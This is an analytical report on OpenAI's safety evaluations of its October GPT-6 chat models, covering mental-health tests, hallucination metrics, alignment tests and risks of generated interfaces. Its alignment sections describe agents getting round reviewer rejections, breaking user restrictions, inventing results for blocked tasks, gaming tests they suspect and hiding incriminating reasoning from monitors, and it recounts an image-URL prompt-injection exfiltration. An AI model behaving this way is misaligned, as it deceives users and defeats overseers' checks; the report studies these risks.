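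The simulated conversations are the most likely of the three tests to detect an improvement, since they are long and the user can reveal things gradually. HealthBench rewards awareness of context, but this often means remembering a medical fact such as a pregnancy. MentalHealthBench includes high-risk conversations, and a criterion could require the model to connect two remarks. None of the three isolates the skill, because a higher score could equally come from better replies to users who say outright that they are suicidal.

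The Astra card includes a test designed for this purpose. OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, and the model had to recognise the danger and de-escalate. OpenAI reported significant gains for Astra on every set. This is the most relevant published evidence for the October claim, but it is indirect because Astra is a larger model that OpenAI did not tune for everyday chat, and picking up scattered hints may be one of the hardest skills for a small model like Luna.

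A cleaner test would give the model the same final message after two different histories. The request for a letter to a sister might follow the remarks about the job and the dog in one version and a conversation about the sister's birthday in the other. A model that uses history well should ask gently about suicide in the first version and simply write the letter in the second. If it asks in both, it has become more cautious overall without getting better at recognizing risk from the history.

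OpenAI built a safeguard that carries notes about safety, called safety summaries, from one conversation into another. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found that safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It is unclear whether these are relative gains or percentage points. If 60% of responses were safe before, for example, a relative gain of 39% would raise that to about 83%, while a gain of 39 points would raise it to 99%.

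The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A wrong note that someone has been suicidal could affect how ChatGPT treats an innocent question weeks later. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. The safeguard worked with an older model, so an improvement in how ChatGPT uses past conversations may not come from GPT-6.

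*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article, describes research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The article appeared two days after the launch, so the research almost certainly covers older models. If the same is true of the October models, better use of history would help them spot distress, which chatbots already do fairly well, rather than refer people to help.

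### Automatic graders and real people

In all three tests, a language model grades another model's replies. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared such a grader with human experts in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* and found that it agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. Random errors at that rate would make a true 9-point gap between two models look like 6 points. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a grader biased towards a warm tone could score the warmer model higher even if its advice is worse.

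The simulated users may also be unrealistic, since people in a crisis may write less clearly, leave for hours or hide what they intend. The best outside check is an evaluation that Transluce, a research organisation, published on 31 August. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, and scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped to define. It made the simulated users more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots.

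Transluce tested models released up to July 2026, so its results don't cover the August or October models. The newest models it tested reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The remaining problems often occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping with a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. A model that OpenAI has trained to be useful from its first sentence could be especially prone to this, but no published test has examined that possibility.

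OpenAI tests models without the safeguards around them, but Transluce found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer chatbots than through the API. A poor score for the model alone is therefore a more serious warning for conversations about mental health than for requests about weapons, where a classifier is more likely to stop the reply.

Even a perfectly realistic simulation doesn't measure what happens after the last message. A reply that recommends a crisis line gets the same score whether or not the person calls, and a model can comply with every policy while someone talks to it each night instead of to a friend. OpenAI could learn more by asking consenting users a week later whether they had contacted anyone, although those who were worst off would probably be the least likely to answer.

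## Factual accuracy, honesty and respect for limits

People often can't check ChatGPT's answers about tax or the law any better than its answers about their health, so OpenAI tests its models for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. By OpenAI's count, the October models made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 on nearly all measures. The alignment tests in the same card cover other problems, such as misleading someone about where a correct fact came from or finishing a task by doing something the user had ruled out.

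### Errors in real conversations

OpenAI has measured factual errors in two ways, by counting false claims and by counting answers that contain at least one. In May, it found 37.3% fewer inaccuracies with GPT-5.5 Instant in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In August, 9to5Mac reported that in OpenAI's test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

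The share of faulty answers falls when answers get shorter, even if the model knows no more than before. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others:

| Claims in the answer | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 33% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 8 | 15% |

Cutting answers from 20 claims to 8 would make faulty answers 55% less common. That 60% cut is as large as the one in OpenAI's example about cycling to the beach, but the length adjustment on HealthBench implies that Sol's answers there were only about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Shortening answers by a fifth would make faulty ones about 17% less common, so most of the 68% drop probably came from getting more facts right.

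The May and August results can't be combined to show that errors fell by 80% in three months, because the first counts inaccuracies, the second counts answers, and the prompts were different. Improvement on "nearly all measures" in October means that the October models did not improve on at least one, which would matter more for questions about medicines than for questions about films.

OpenAI lists a separate test on cases that users flagged. To build such a set, a developer typically collects conversations in which someone marked an answer as wrong, removes that answer and has the new model reply to the same message. A grader then checks the new reply. The set uses real questions, including vague and badly worded ones that a test writer might not think of. But it leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice, such as a wrong filing deadline that someone may not discover until they are fined.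 Users also sometimes flag correct answers.

A set built from an older model's errors favours its successor. Imagine two equally accurate models that each get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with 60 of those questions in common:

| Questions in the test | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| The 100 that the old model got wrong | 100 | 60 |
| The 100 that the new model got wrong | 60 | 100 |

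On questions the old model got wrong, the new model appears to make 40% fewer mistakes, although it is no better overall. Rerunning the old model on those questions removes part of this bias, because some of its errors were one-off slips. If the old model correctly answered 20 of the 40 questions that only it had missed, the new model's apparent lead would shrink to 25%.

The effect on the October result depends on which model made the errors OpenAI used. If the flagged answers came from GPT-5.5 Instant, neither GPT-5.6 nor GPT-6 made them, so the set is reasonably fair to both. If they came from the August models, selection explains part of any October gain. A random sample of ordinary questions doesn't have this bias, so a gain there would be better evidence than a large gain on flagged cases.

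OpenAI's 26 October addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra includes hallucinations and user-flagged cases. Terra is a model for ChatGPT Work and Codex, so its results can't establish how accurate the Chat tab is.

### Web search and difficult questions

OpenAI also claims in its announcement that the October models are better at deciding when to search the web, support their answers better, and get the key point right more often on difficult questions. It doesn't say how large these improvements are. Its 44% figure for web searches covers only how soon the answer starts.

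A model can search too rarely or too often. If it answers a question about this week's train strike from memory, the answer is probably out of date, and if it looks up the capital of Peru, it wastes the user's time. A developer could eliminate the first mistake by making the model search every time, but the model would then make the second more often. Better judgement means fewer mistakes of one kind without more of the other, so it can't be measured by how often the model searches.

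An answer is well supported if the pages it cites contain what it claims. Support is easier to grade than truth, because the grader needs only the answer and the pages. But if a museum has left last year's prices online, ChatGPT can cite the page accurately and still give a family the wrong total. The citation still helps, because the parents can open the page and notice the date.

Grading whether a reply gets the key point right catches failures that counting errors misses. If a tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn, a reply might correctly explain how deposits work and how to file a complaint without addressing normal wear. It would contain no false claims but wouldn't answer the question. A model can also make fewer errors by committing to less, so a fall in errors might just reflect caution. If the October models also get the key point right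 more often, caution can't be the whole explanation.

GPT-5.6 was a fairly strong baseline here because OpenAI had already tuned Sol for the August release to be more reliable with facts and to offer corrections instead of simply agreeing with the user.

### Restrictions, automatic review and warnings

The alignment tests mostly measure what a model does when it meets an obstacle to finishing a task, such as a restriction, an automatic review or a broken tool.

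GPT-5.6 set a low standard in this respect. In its July card for the model, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more prone than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in agentic coding tasks. Mowshowitz, reviewing that card, saw a problem with ignoring users' restrictions and "a lying problem". A model could therefore improve on GPT-5.6 and still be no better than GPT-5.5. These findings concern the July version, and the August version in the Chat tab may have behaved differently.

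A restriction limits how the model may do a task. For example, someone might ask an agent to free up 20 gigabytes on a laptop without deleting any photos. If duplicate photos take up most of the space, the easiest way to reach the target is to delete them, which breaks the rule. The grader has to check what the agent did, because an agent can promise to leave the photos alone and then delete them. A good agent would clear what it can, report that it fell short and ask about the duplicates.

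In automatic review, a second system approves or rejects an action before the agent carries it out. If the reviewer rejects a command to delete a folder and the agent then empties the folder one file at a time, the agent technically complies but defeats the purpose of the decision. But an agent may legitimately propose a narrower command that addresses the reviewer's objection, so a grader can't count every retry as a violation.

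Warnings require more judgement. A note at the top of a spreadsheet might read "Payroll uses column F, please don't edit". The user never gave that instruction, and OpenAI trains its models to distrust instructions in files because of prompt injection. The model should heed a note like this but ignore hidden instructions to email the file to a stranger. Training against prompt injection could therefore make a model worse at respecting warnings. The October models resisted most injection attacks, so it is important to check whether they still heed genuine warnings.

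GPT-6 Astra's results give some reason to expect progress. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within safety and security boundaries and its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. In realistic browsing and office environments, it was significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, losing data or getting around controls.

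OpenAI says the September models brought Astra's advances in factuality and alignment to cheaper models. It is therefore plausible that the October models also improve on GPT-5.6, although Luna may stop following a restriction that Astra would keep following.

Comparisons with the September models need particular care because OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests that month. It put Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix to the Astra card, so a score from the main text and one from the appendix may come from different versions of a test with the same name.

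### Admitting that a task is blocked

OpenAI calls one of its tests of honesty with users "blocker deception". It tests whether the model hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task. For example, a user might upload three contracts and ask for a summary of each, but the third file is password-protected. The model would be deceiving the user if it guessed the third summary from the file name instead of summarising the first two and explaining that it couldn't open the third.

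A reply can also mislead more subtly, without containing a false sentence. If it is headed "Summary of your contracts" but covers only two of the user's three contracts, a busy reader could easily assume that it covers all three. A model's score can change considerably depending on whether the grader counts this as deception.

Training can produce this behaviour unintentionally. If the grader can't distinguish a real summary from an invented one, a model gets more reward for inventing the third summary than for reporting that it couldn't open the file. OpenAI described this problem when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had removed the images from a set of questions about charts and found that its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

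OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, again includes a test of blocker deception. OpenAI drops some tests once recent models score near the maximum, as it did with two older prompt-injection tests in the Astra card. OpenAI kept this one, which suggests that the test can still reveal differences between models. The GPT-6.2 card covers new versions of Astra and Sol, so it can't show whether Luna has become more honest about blocked tasks.

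### The broken search tool

A broken search tool is a blocker that ChatGPT users can meet in everyday use. With the question about the science museum, such a test might run like this:

1. The user asks whether the museum is open this Sunday.
2. The model sends a query to the search tool.
3. The tool returns an error message instead of results.
4. The model tries again and gets the same error.
5. The model writes a reply.

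The model has the error messages in front of it when it writes the reply. The user may see only that ChatGPT tried to search, or nothing at all, and so depends on the reply to learn that the search failed. Suppose the museum does open at 10 on Sundays:

| Reply | Correct? | Honest about the search? |
|---|---|---|
| "I couldn't search the web. From memory, it opens at 10 on Sundays, but check before you go." | Yes | Yes |
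| "It opens at 10 on Sundays." | Yes | Doubtful |
| "The museum's website lists a 10 o'clock opening this Sunday." | Yes | No |

All three replies would pass a test of factual accuracy. The last is deceptive even though the opening time is right, because the model never reached the website. If the museum were closed that day, the first reply would be wrong but still honest, and the family would have had a reason to check.

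The short reply in the middle is the hardest to grade. It contains nothing false about the search, but someone who asks about this Sunday will probably assume that ChatGPT looked it up. Whether it passes depends on how strict the grader is, so two models can only be compared fairly if OpenAI applied the same rule to both.

A model could also get a perfect honesty score by only reporting the failure. Giving the remembered hours with a clear label would be more useful, so a good test should also check whether the reply helps.

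The kind of failure also affects how easily a model can detect it. An error message is hard to miss. An empty list of results could mean that the tool is broken or that no page exists. Old pages returned without an error are the hardest to catch, because the model has to notice the dates itself. Good results with error messages don't show that a model would catch empty or outdated results.

A grader can check the reply in this test against the record of tool calls. If the reply cites a page but the record contains no page, the claim is false, whatever the model's hidden reasoning contains. This helps because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A test that relied on the reasoning could therefore show less deception just because Astra revealed less there. The same doubt applies to Astra's drop in flags on Codex tasks,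 to the extent that the monitor relied on the reasoning.

A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. A search tool that fails at every attempt might look like a test to the model, while one that works twice and then fails looks more like an ordinary outage. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model considers in its hidden reasoning how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Both measures depend on the model writing down its suspicion.

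OpenAI revised the Astra card on 9 September to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Even in a single setting, a model that gave no deceptive replies in 500 independent trials could still have a true deception rate as high as about 0.6%, or up to about 6,000 deceptive replies per million failed searches.

### Tests with tools and ordinary chat

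The broken-search test applies directly to the Chat tab, where ChatGPT can search the web. The blocked-task test is almost as relevant, since people often upload files that ChatGPT can't read properly. Automatic review probably matters least, because it mainly helps with agents that run commands or change files, such as Codex.

Many questions involve no tools. If a student asks for the first line of a novel that the model can only partly reproduce, there is no error message to report and no record of tool calls for a grader to check. A model could learn to disclose every failed search and still present an invented quotation as exact. The hallucination tests are closer to this case, but a test that only counts false claims would penalise "I think it begins roughly like this" as heavily as a confident misquotation, although the hedged answer gives the student a reason to look up the line.

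The tests of restrictions and warnings will become more relevant to ordinary chat as ChatGPT gains access to more of users' accounts. OpenAI says that people on all plans have been able to connect iCloud Mail and Calendar since 27 October, and that ChatGPT can change calendar events as well as read them. Someone who asks it to find a time for lunch with a colleague "but don't move anything" relies on it to obey that restriction.

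## Safeguards for the charts, forms and tools that ChatGPT generates

ChatGPT may now answer a question about saving for retirement with a working calculator instead of text, and the calculator can contain errors that the text around it doesn't reveal. OpenAI's safety tests for the October models mostly cover what a model writes and how it uses tools. The company does not appear to have published a safety test specifically for the interfaces that Intelligent UI produces, although some existing tests would catch some of the problems.

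### Ready-made parts and a compiler

OpenAI describes its stock of parts as "a library of native, streamable components", according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for organisations. A native component belongs to the app itself, and a streamable one can appear before the rest of the answer is ready. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reported from OpenAI's press briefing that the company had trained the GPT-6 models on this library. One of OpenAI's examples was a plan for a lamb roast. The process probably works roughly like this:

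1. The model decides that an interactive answer would help more than text alone.
2. It selects a control for the number of guests, a shopping list and a timed checklist from the library.
3. It fills in the ingredients, the cooking times and the rule that links the quantities to the number of guests.
4. The compiler, a program that translates the model's output into something the app can display, shows each part as it becomes ready.
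5. The user changes six guests to eight, and the shopping list updates.

The last step presumably needs no new reply from the model. If so, the rule from step 3 determines every later result, and the model can't check again for mistakes.

A model could instead write a small web page from scratch, in the code that ordinary websites use. OpenAI has not said what its components can and can't do, so this comparison is an inference from how such libraries usually work:

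| Problem | Free-form code | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons overlap or the tool crashes | Possible in any answer | Rare, if OpenAI has tested the parts |
| The tool sends what the user types to a stranger's server | Possible unless the app blocks it | Impossible, if no part can contact other sites |
| A form imitates a bank's login page | Easy | Harder, because the parts share ChatGPT's design |
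| A calculator uses the wrong formula | Possible | Possible |
| A button has a misleading label | Possible | Possible |

A library can limit what a tool can do, but the model still chooses the words, numbers and formulas. The limits may also be looser than they look, because the library can prevent less when the model writes more of the program. OpenAI's examples include a retro game, which would be hard to build from ready-made buttons and charts unless the model also wrote some of the program.

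### What OpenAI evaluated

OpenAI says that it evaluated interfaces for clarity, usefulness and completeness. These measures of quality overlap only partly with safety. A medicine chart that leaves out the maximum dose should fail on completeness, but a tidy form that collects a passport number, a home address and a mother's maiden name could pass on all three measures, even though those details could be used for identity theft.

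The October card and OpenAI's addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra both include tests of harmful replies, attacks, health advice and accuracy, but none of these tests is specifically about generated interfaces.

Some of these tests may still have included interactive answers. If OpenAI left Intelligent UI on, the grader may have read the model's description of the interface without seeing the finished screen. It could catch a forbidden sentence on a button but miss that a warning was in tiny grey type. If OpenAI switched the feature off, the scores cover only text answers, and the model might behave differently when it can build a tool. OpenAI could settle this by stating which setting it used.

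OpenAI has published design rules for outside companies that build tools in ChatGPT. For example, a floating window should close when its session ends and should not contain too many controls. These rules are about ease of use, and readers can learn little from them about the interfaces that the model generates itself.

### Calculators with the wrong formula

Digital Matters advises organisations to have staff check the results of generated tools before using them in a budget or a board memo, because the tools look finished and official. One of OpenAI's own examples, a retirement savings calculator, shows how much can go wrong. Suppose someone plans to save $300 a month for 30 years at 5% interest a year, added monthly:

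| How the calculator works | Result |
|---|---|
| Correctly, with each payment earning interest from the month it is made | About $250,000 |
| Incorrectly, with all the payments earning interest for the full 30 years | About $483,000 |
| Correctly, and adjusted for 2% inflation a year | About $138,000 |

The second calculator is wrong. The first is correct but could mislead someone who forgets about inflation, so a good tool would also show the third figure or at least mention it.

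A wrong number in a paragraph is a single error, but a wrong formula gives a new wrong number each time the user moves a slider, and users may trust the result more because it responds sensibly to each change. A quick check can also miss the fault. For example, the correct and faulty formulas both give $108,000 at zero interest.

Recipes have a similar problem. The ingredients for a roast increase roughly in proportion to the number of guests, but the cooking time depends mostly on the size of each joint. If a host doubled the guests and bought a second joint of the same size, and the model doubled the cooking time too, the meat would be overcooked.

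OpenAI's hallucination tests might catch a wrong result that appears when a generated tool first opens, if the grader checks it, but they would probably miss a formula that fails only with other inputs. HealthBench has the same limitation. Its doctor-written criteria can cover the dose in a written reply, but not the dose a generated calculator shows for a child of a different weight.

This is one of the easier risks to test. OpenAI could have the model build 1,000 common calculators, enter a wide range of values in each and compare the results with those of trusted software. It could then publish separate error rates for Sol and Luna. Luna may well make more mistakes.

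### Forms that invite personal data

People are used to completing forms, so they may fill in a box labelled "Date of birth" without considering whether the task requires it. They may be more likely to consider this if ChatGPT asks for the same detail in a sentence.

The closest experimental evidence is a trial of text chatbots with 502 people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). Chatbots instructed to extract personal details obtained significantly more than ordinary ones. The trial shows that the design of a conversation can affect how much people disclose, but not that ChatGPT's forms have this effect, since nobody instructed ChatGPT to collect data and the participants were not filling in forms.

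Users may also not know who receives the answers they enter in a form. According to OpenAI's release notes, plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, have been able to include forms since 29 September. OpenAI's design rules encourage partners to make their tools feel like a natural part of ChatGPT. This makes the product easier to use, but it may also make a partner's form look much like one that the model generated. Someone booking a hotel could give a phone number to another company while believing that only OpenAI would receive it.

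None of the eight categories that OpenAI scored with difficult prompts for adults covers needless requests for personal data, so the model could pass all of them even if it asked for a home address on every form. A more direct test would be to have the model build forms for common tasks and then check each form for fields that the task does not require, such as a home address on a form for splitting a restaurant bill.

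### Manipulative design

An interface's layout can also influence people's choices. Common techniques include a pre-ticked box, a large "Accept" button beside a faint "No thanks", and a countdown to a fake deadline.

Language models can produce deceptive designs without being asked. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to build parts of an invented online shop with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. The participants made neutral requests, such as asking it to make a sale more likely. All 20 websites contained at least one deceptive design, with an average of five, and GPT-4 gave no warnings. The model had presumably learned these designs from real shops.

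The October models are much newer, and Intelligent UI users are usually asking for help for themselves, not trying to sell something. Both differences probably reduce the risk. But the model also draws on commercial web pages, and ChatGPT has had shopping features in which a product comparison could favour one product through size, colour or order.

A fixed library gives limited protection against deception because the same part can be used honestly or dishonestly. The timer a cook uses for lamb can also count down to the end of a fake sale.

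OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance come closest to covering the charts, forms and tools that ChatGPT generates. They might catch a button labeled "Stay and talk to me" if the grader reads the labels. A counter showing that a teenager has chatted with ChatGPT for 40 days in a row would be harder to catch, because the number breaks no rule on its own. Both October models already did worse on emotional reliance for teenagers, so OpenAI has good reason to test the layout as well as the words.

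### Injected instructions that reach the display

An indirect prompt injection can do harm just by changing what the user sees, even if the model doesn't misuse any tools. For example, a malicious web page might cause the model to show the wrong price in a comparison or attach a fraudulent link to a "Book now" button.

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could use ChatGPT's display to steal text from a conversation. Hidden instructions could make ChatGPT include an image whose web address contained that text. When the app loaded the image, it sent the text to the attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI later added a check on such addresses. A library that allows images and links only from approved sources would offer similar protection, but OpenAI has not said whether its library works this way.

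Sol resisted about 97% of indirect attacks in the prompt-injection test. The test would catch these cases only if it counts an altered display as a successful attack, not just forbidden actions such as sending an email.

The danger would increase if generated buttons could act outside the conversation. In *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器*, published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, 梁卡尔 (2026) warned that a model's error can lead to a real operation once an interface connects to other systems. 梁卡尔 recommends that companies verify identities, keep sessions separate and run generated tools in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox would be enough for most of OpenAI's own examples for Intelligent UI, such as bill splitters and games, because they work within the chat. A button that moved a meeting in someone's calendar would also need a confirmation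 step that the model can't write or reword, because an attacker who controls the label could put "Save" on a button that deletes everything.

### Content that appears before a check is complete

An interface that appears bit by bit raises the same problem for classifiers as an answer that starts early. Interactive answers also spread their content out, as in OpenAI's bicycle example, which has separate tabs for the frame, wheels, drivetrain, brakes and cockpit. If a model split a dangerous procedure across five tabs in the same way, a classifier that checked each tab separately might flag none of them.

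Tabs can also help, because ChatGPT could use the time before the user opens the second one to check all the tabs.

Holding back each part of an answer until a classifier has checked it need not add much delay if the model keeps writing during the checks. Suppose an answer has five parts, each of which takes 2 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to check. The answer would finish at 10.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds without checks and 11.5 seconds if the model waited for each check before continuing. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT holds parts back, or whether its classifiers, including the one that blocks some content for teenagers, check the text inside charts and buttons.

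The difficult prompts and the multi-turn jailbreak test could detect the dangerous content if the grader reads every tab, but they can't measure how much of it reaches the screen before a classifier reacts. To measure that, OpenAI would have to test the complete product and record what the user could see at each moment.

### Google's generated interfaces

Google introduced a similar feature with its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. Wheatley found that ChatGPT's version resembled it but was more colourful and had more graphics. The main difference for safety is how the two companies build the interface. In one version of Google's feature, called dynamic view, the model designs and codes a custom interface for each request, so Google can't rely on a fixed set of parts to limit what the code does and has to control the environment in which it runs.

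Google has published more about its testing than OpenAI has so far. In *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025), people compared generated pages with ordinary text answers and with pages made by human experts for the same requests. Ignoring generation time, people strongly preferred the generated pages to the text. The experts' pages did better overall, but the generated ones were at least comparable in about half of cases. The team released the experts' pages so others could repeat the comparison.

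The comparison left out the time Google's system took to produce a page, which Google acknowledged could be a minute or more. Google also acknowledged that the results contained occasional inaccuracies. OpenAI's streamable parts should shorten the wait for something useful, but OpenAI has published neither wait times nor quality scores for its interfaces.

Like OpenAI's three criteria, Google's comparison measured quality. A person who prefers an attractive mortgage calculator to a page of text may never check its formula, so a tool can get a high preference score and still have any of the faults described above. Neither company's published results show which approach is safer.

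### Controls for users and administrators

Users can choose a simpler style under "Layout and visuals" on the web, or ask for a different format in the conversation. Wheatley reports that ChatGPT will turn a text answer into an interactive one on request. Choosing a simpler style can reduce how often users see generated forms, but it doesn't make those forms safer. Subscribers who choose the Pro reasoning option don't get Intelligent UI.

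Administrators have less choice. Digital Matters found that, as of 10 October, they could switch off GPT-6 Sol in an Enterprise workspace, but it found no separate switch for Intelligent UI. A hospital that wanted to keep the model but not let staff use generated dose calculators would therefore have to give up the model in the Chat tab or rely on a written rule. Neither would affect employees who use free personal accounts, where Luna generates the same kinds of tools.

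Generated tools also keep some information. OpenAI says in its help article that a checklist can survive a refresh of the chat but does not carry over to another chat. This is convenient for a shopping list, but two coworkers who ask for the same safety checklist in separate chats may get different items, and neither would see what the other had ticked.

OpenAI's release notes list no change to Intelligent UI between the launch and 30 October. This is weak evidence that the feature has worked well, because the notes mainly announce new features. Some faults would also take a long time to surface. For example, someone who relied on a faulty retirement calculator could save too little for decades before finding out.
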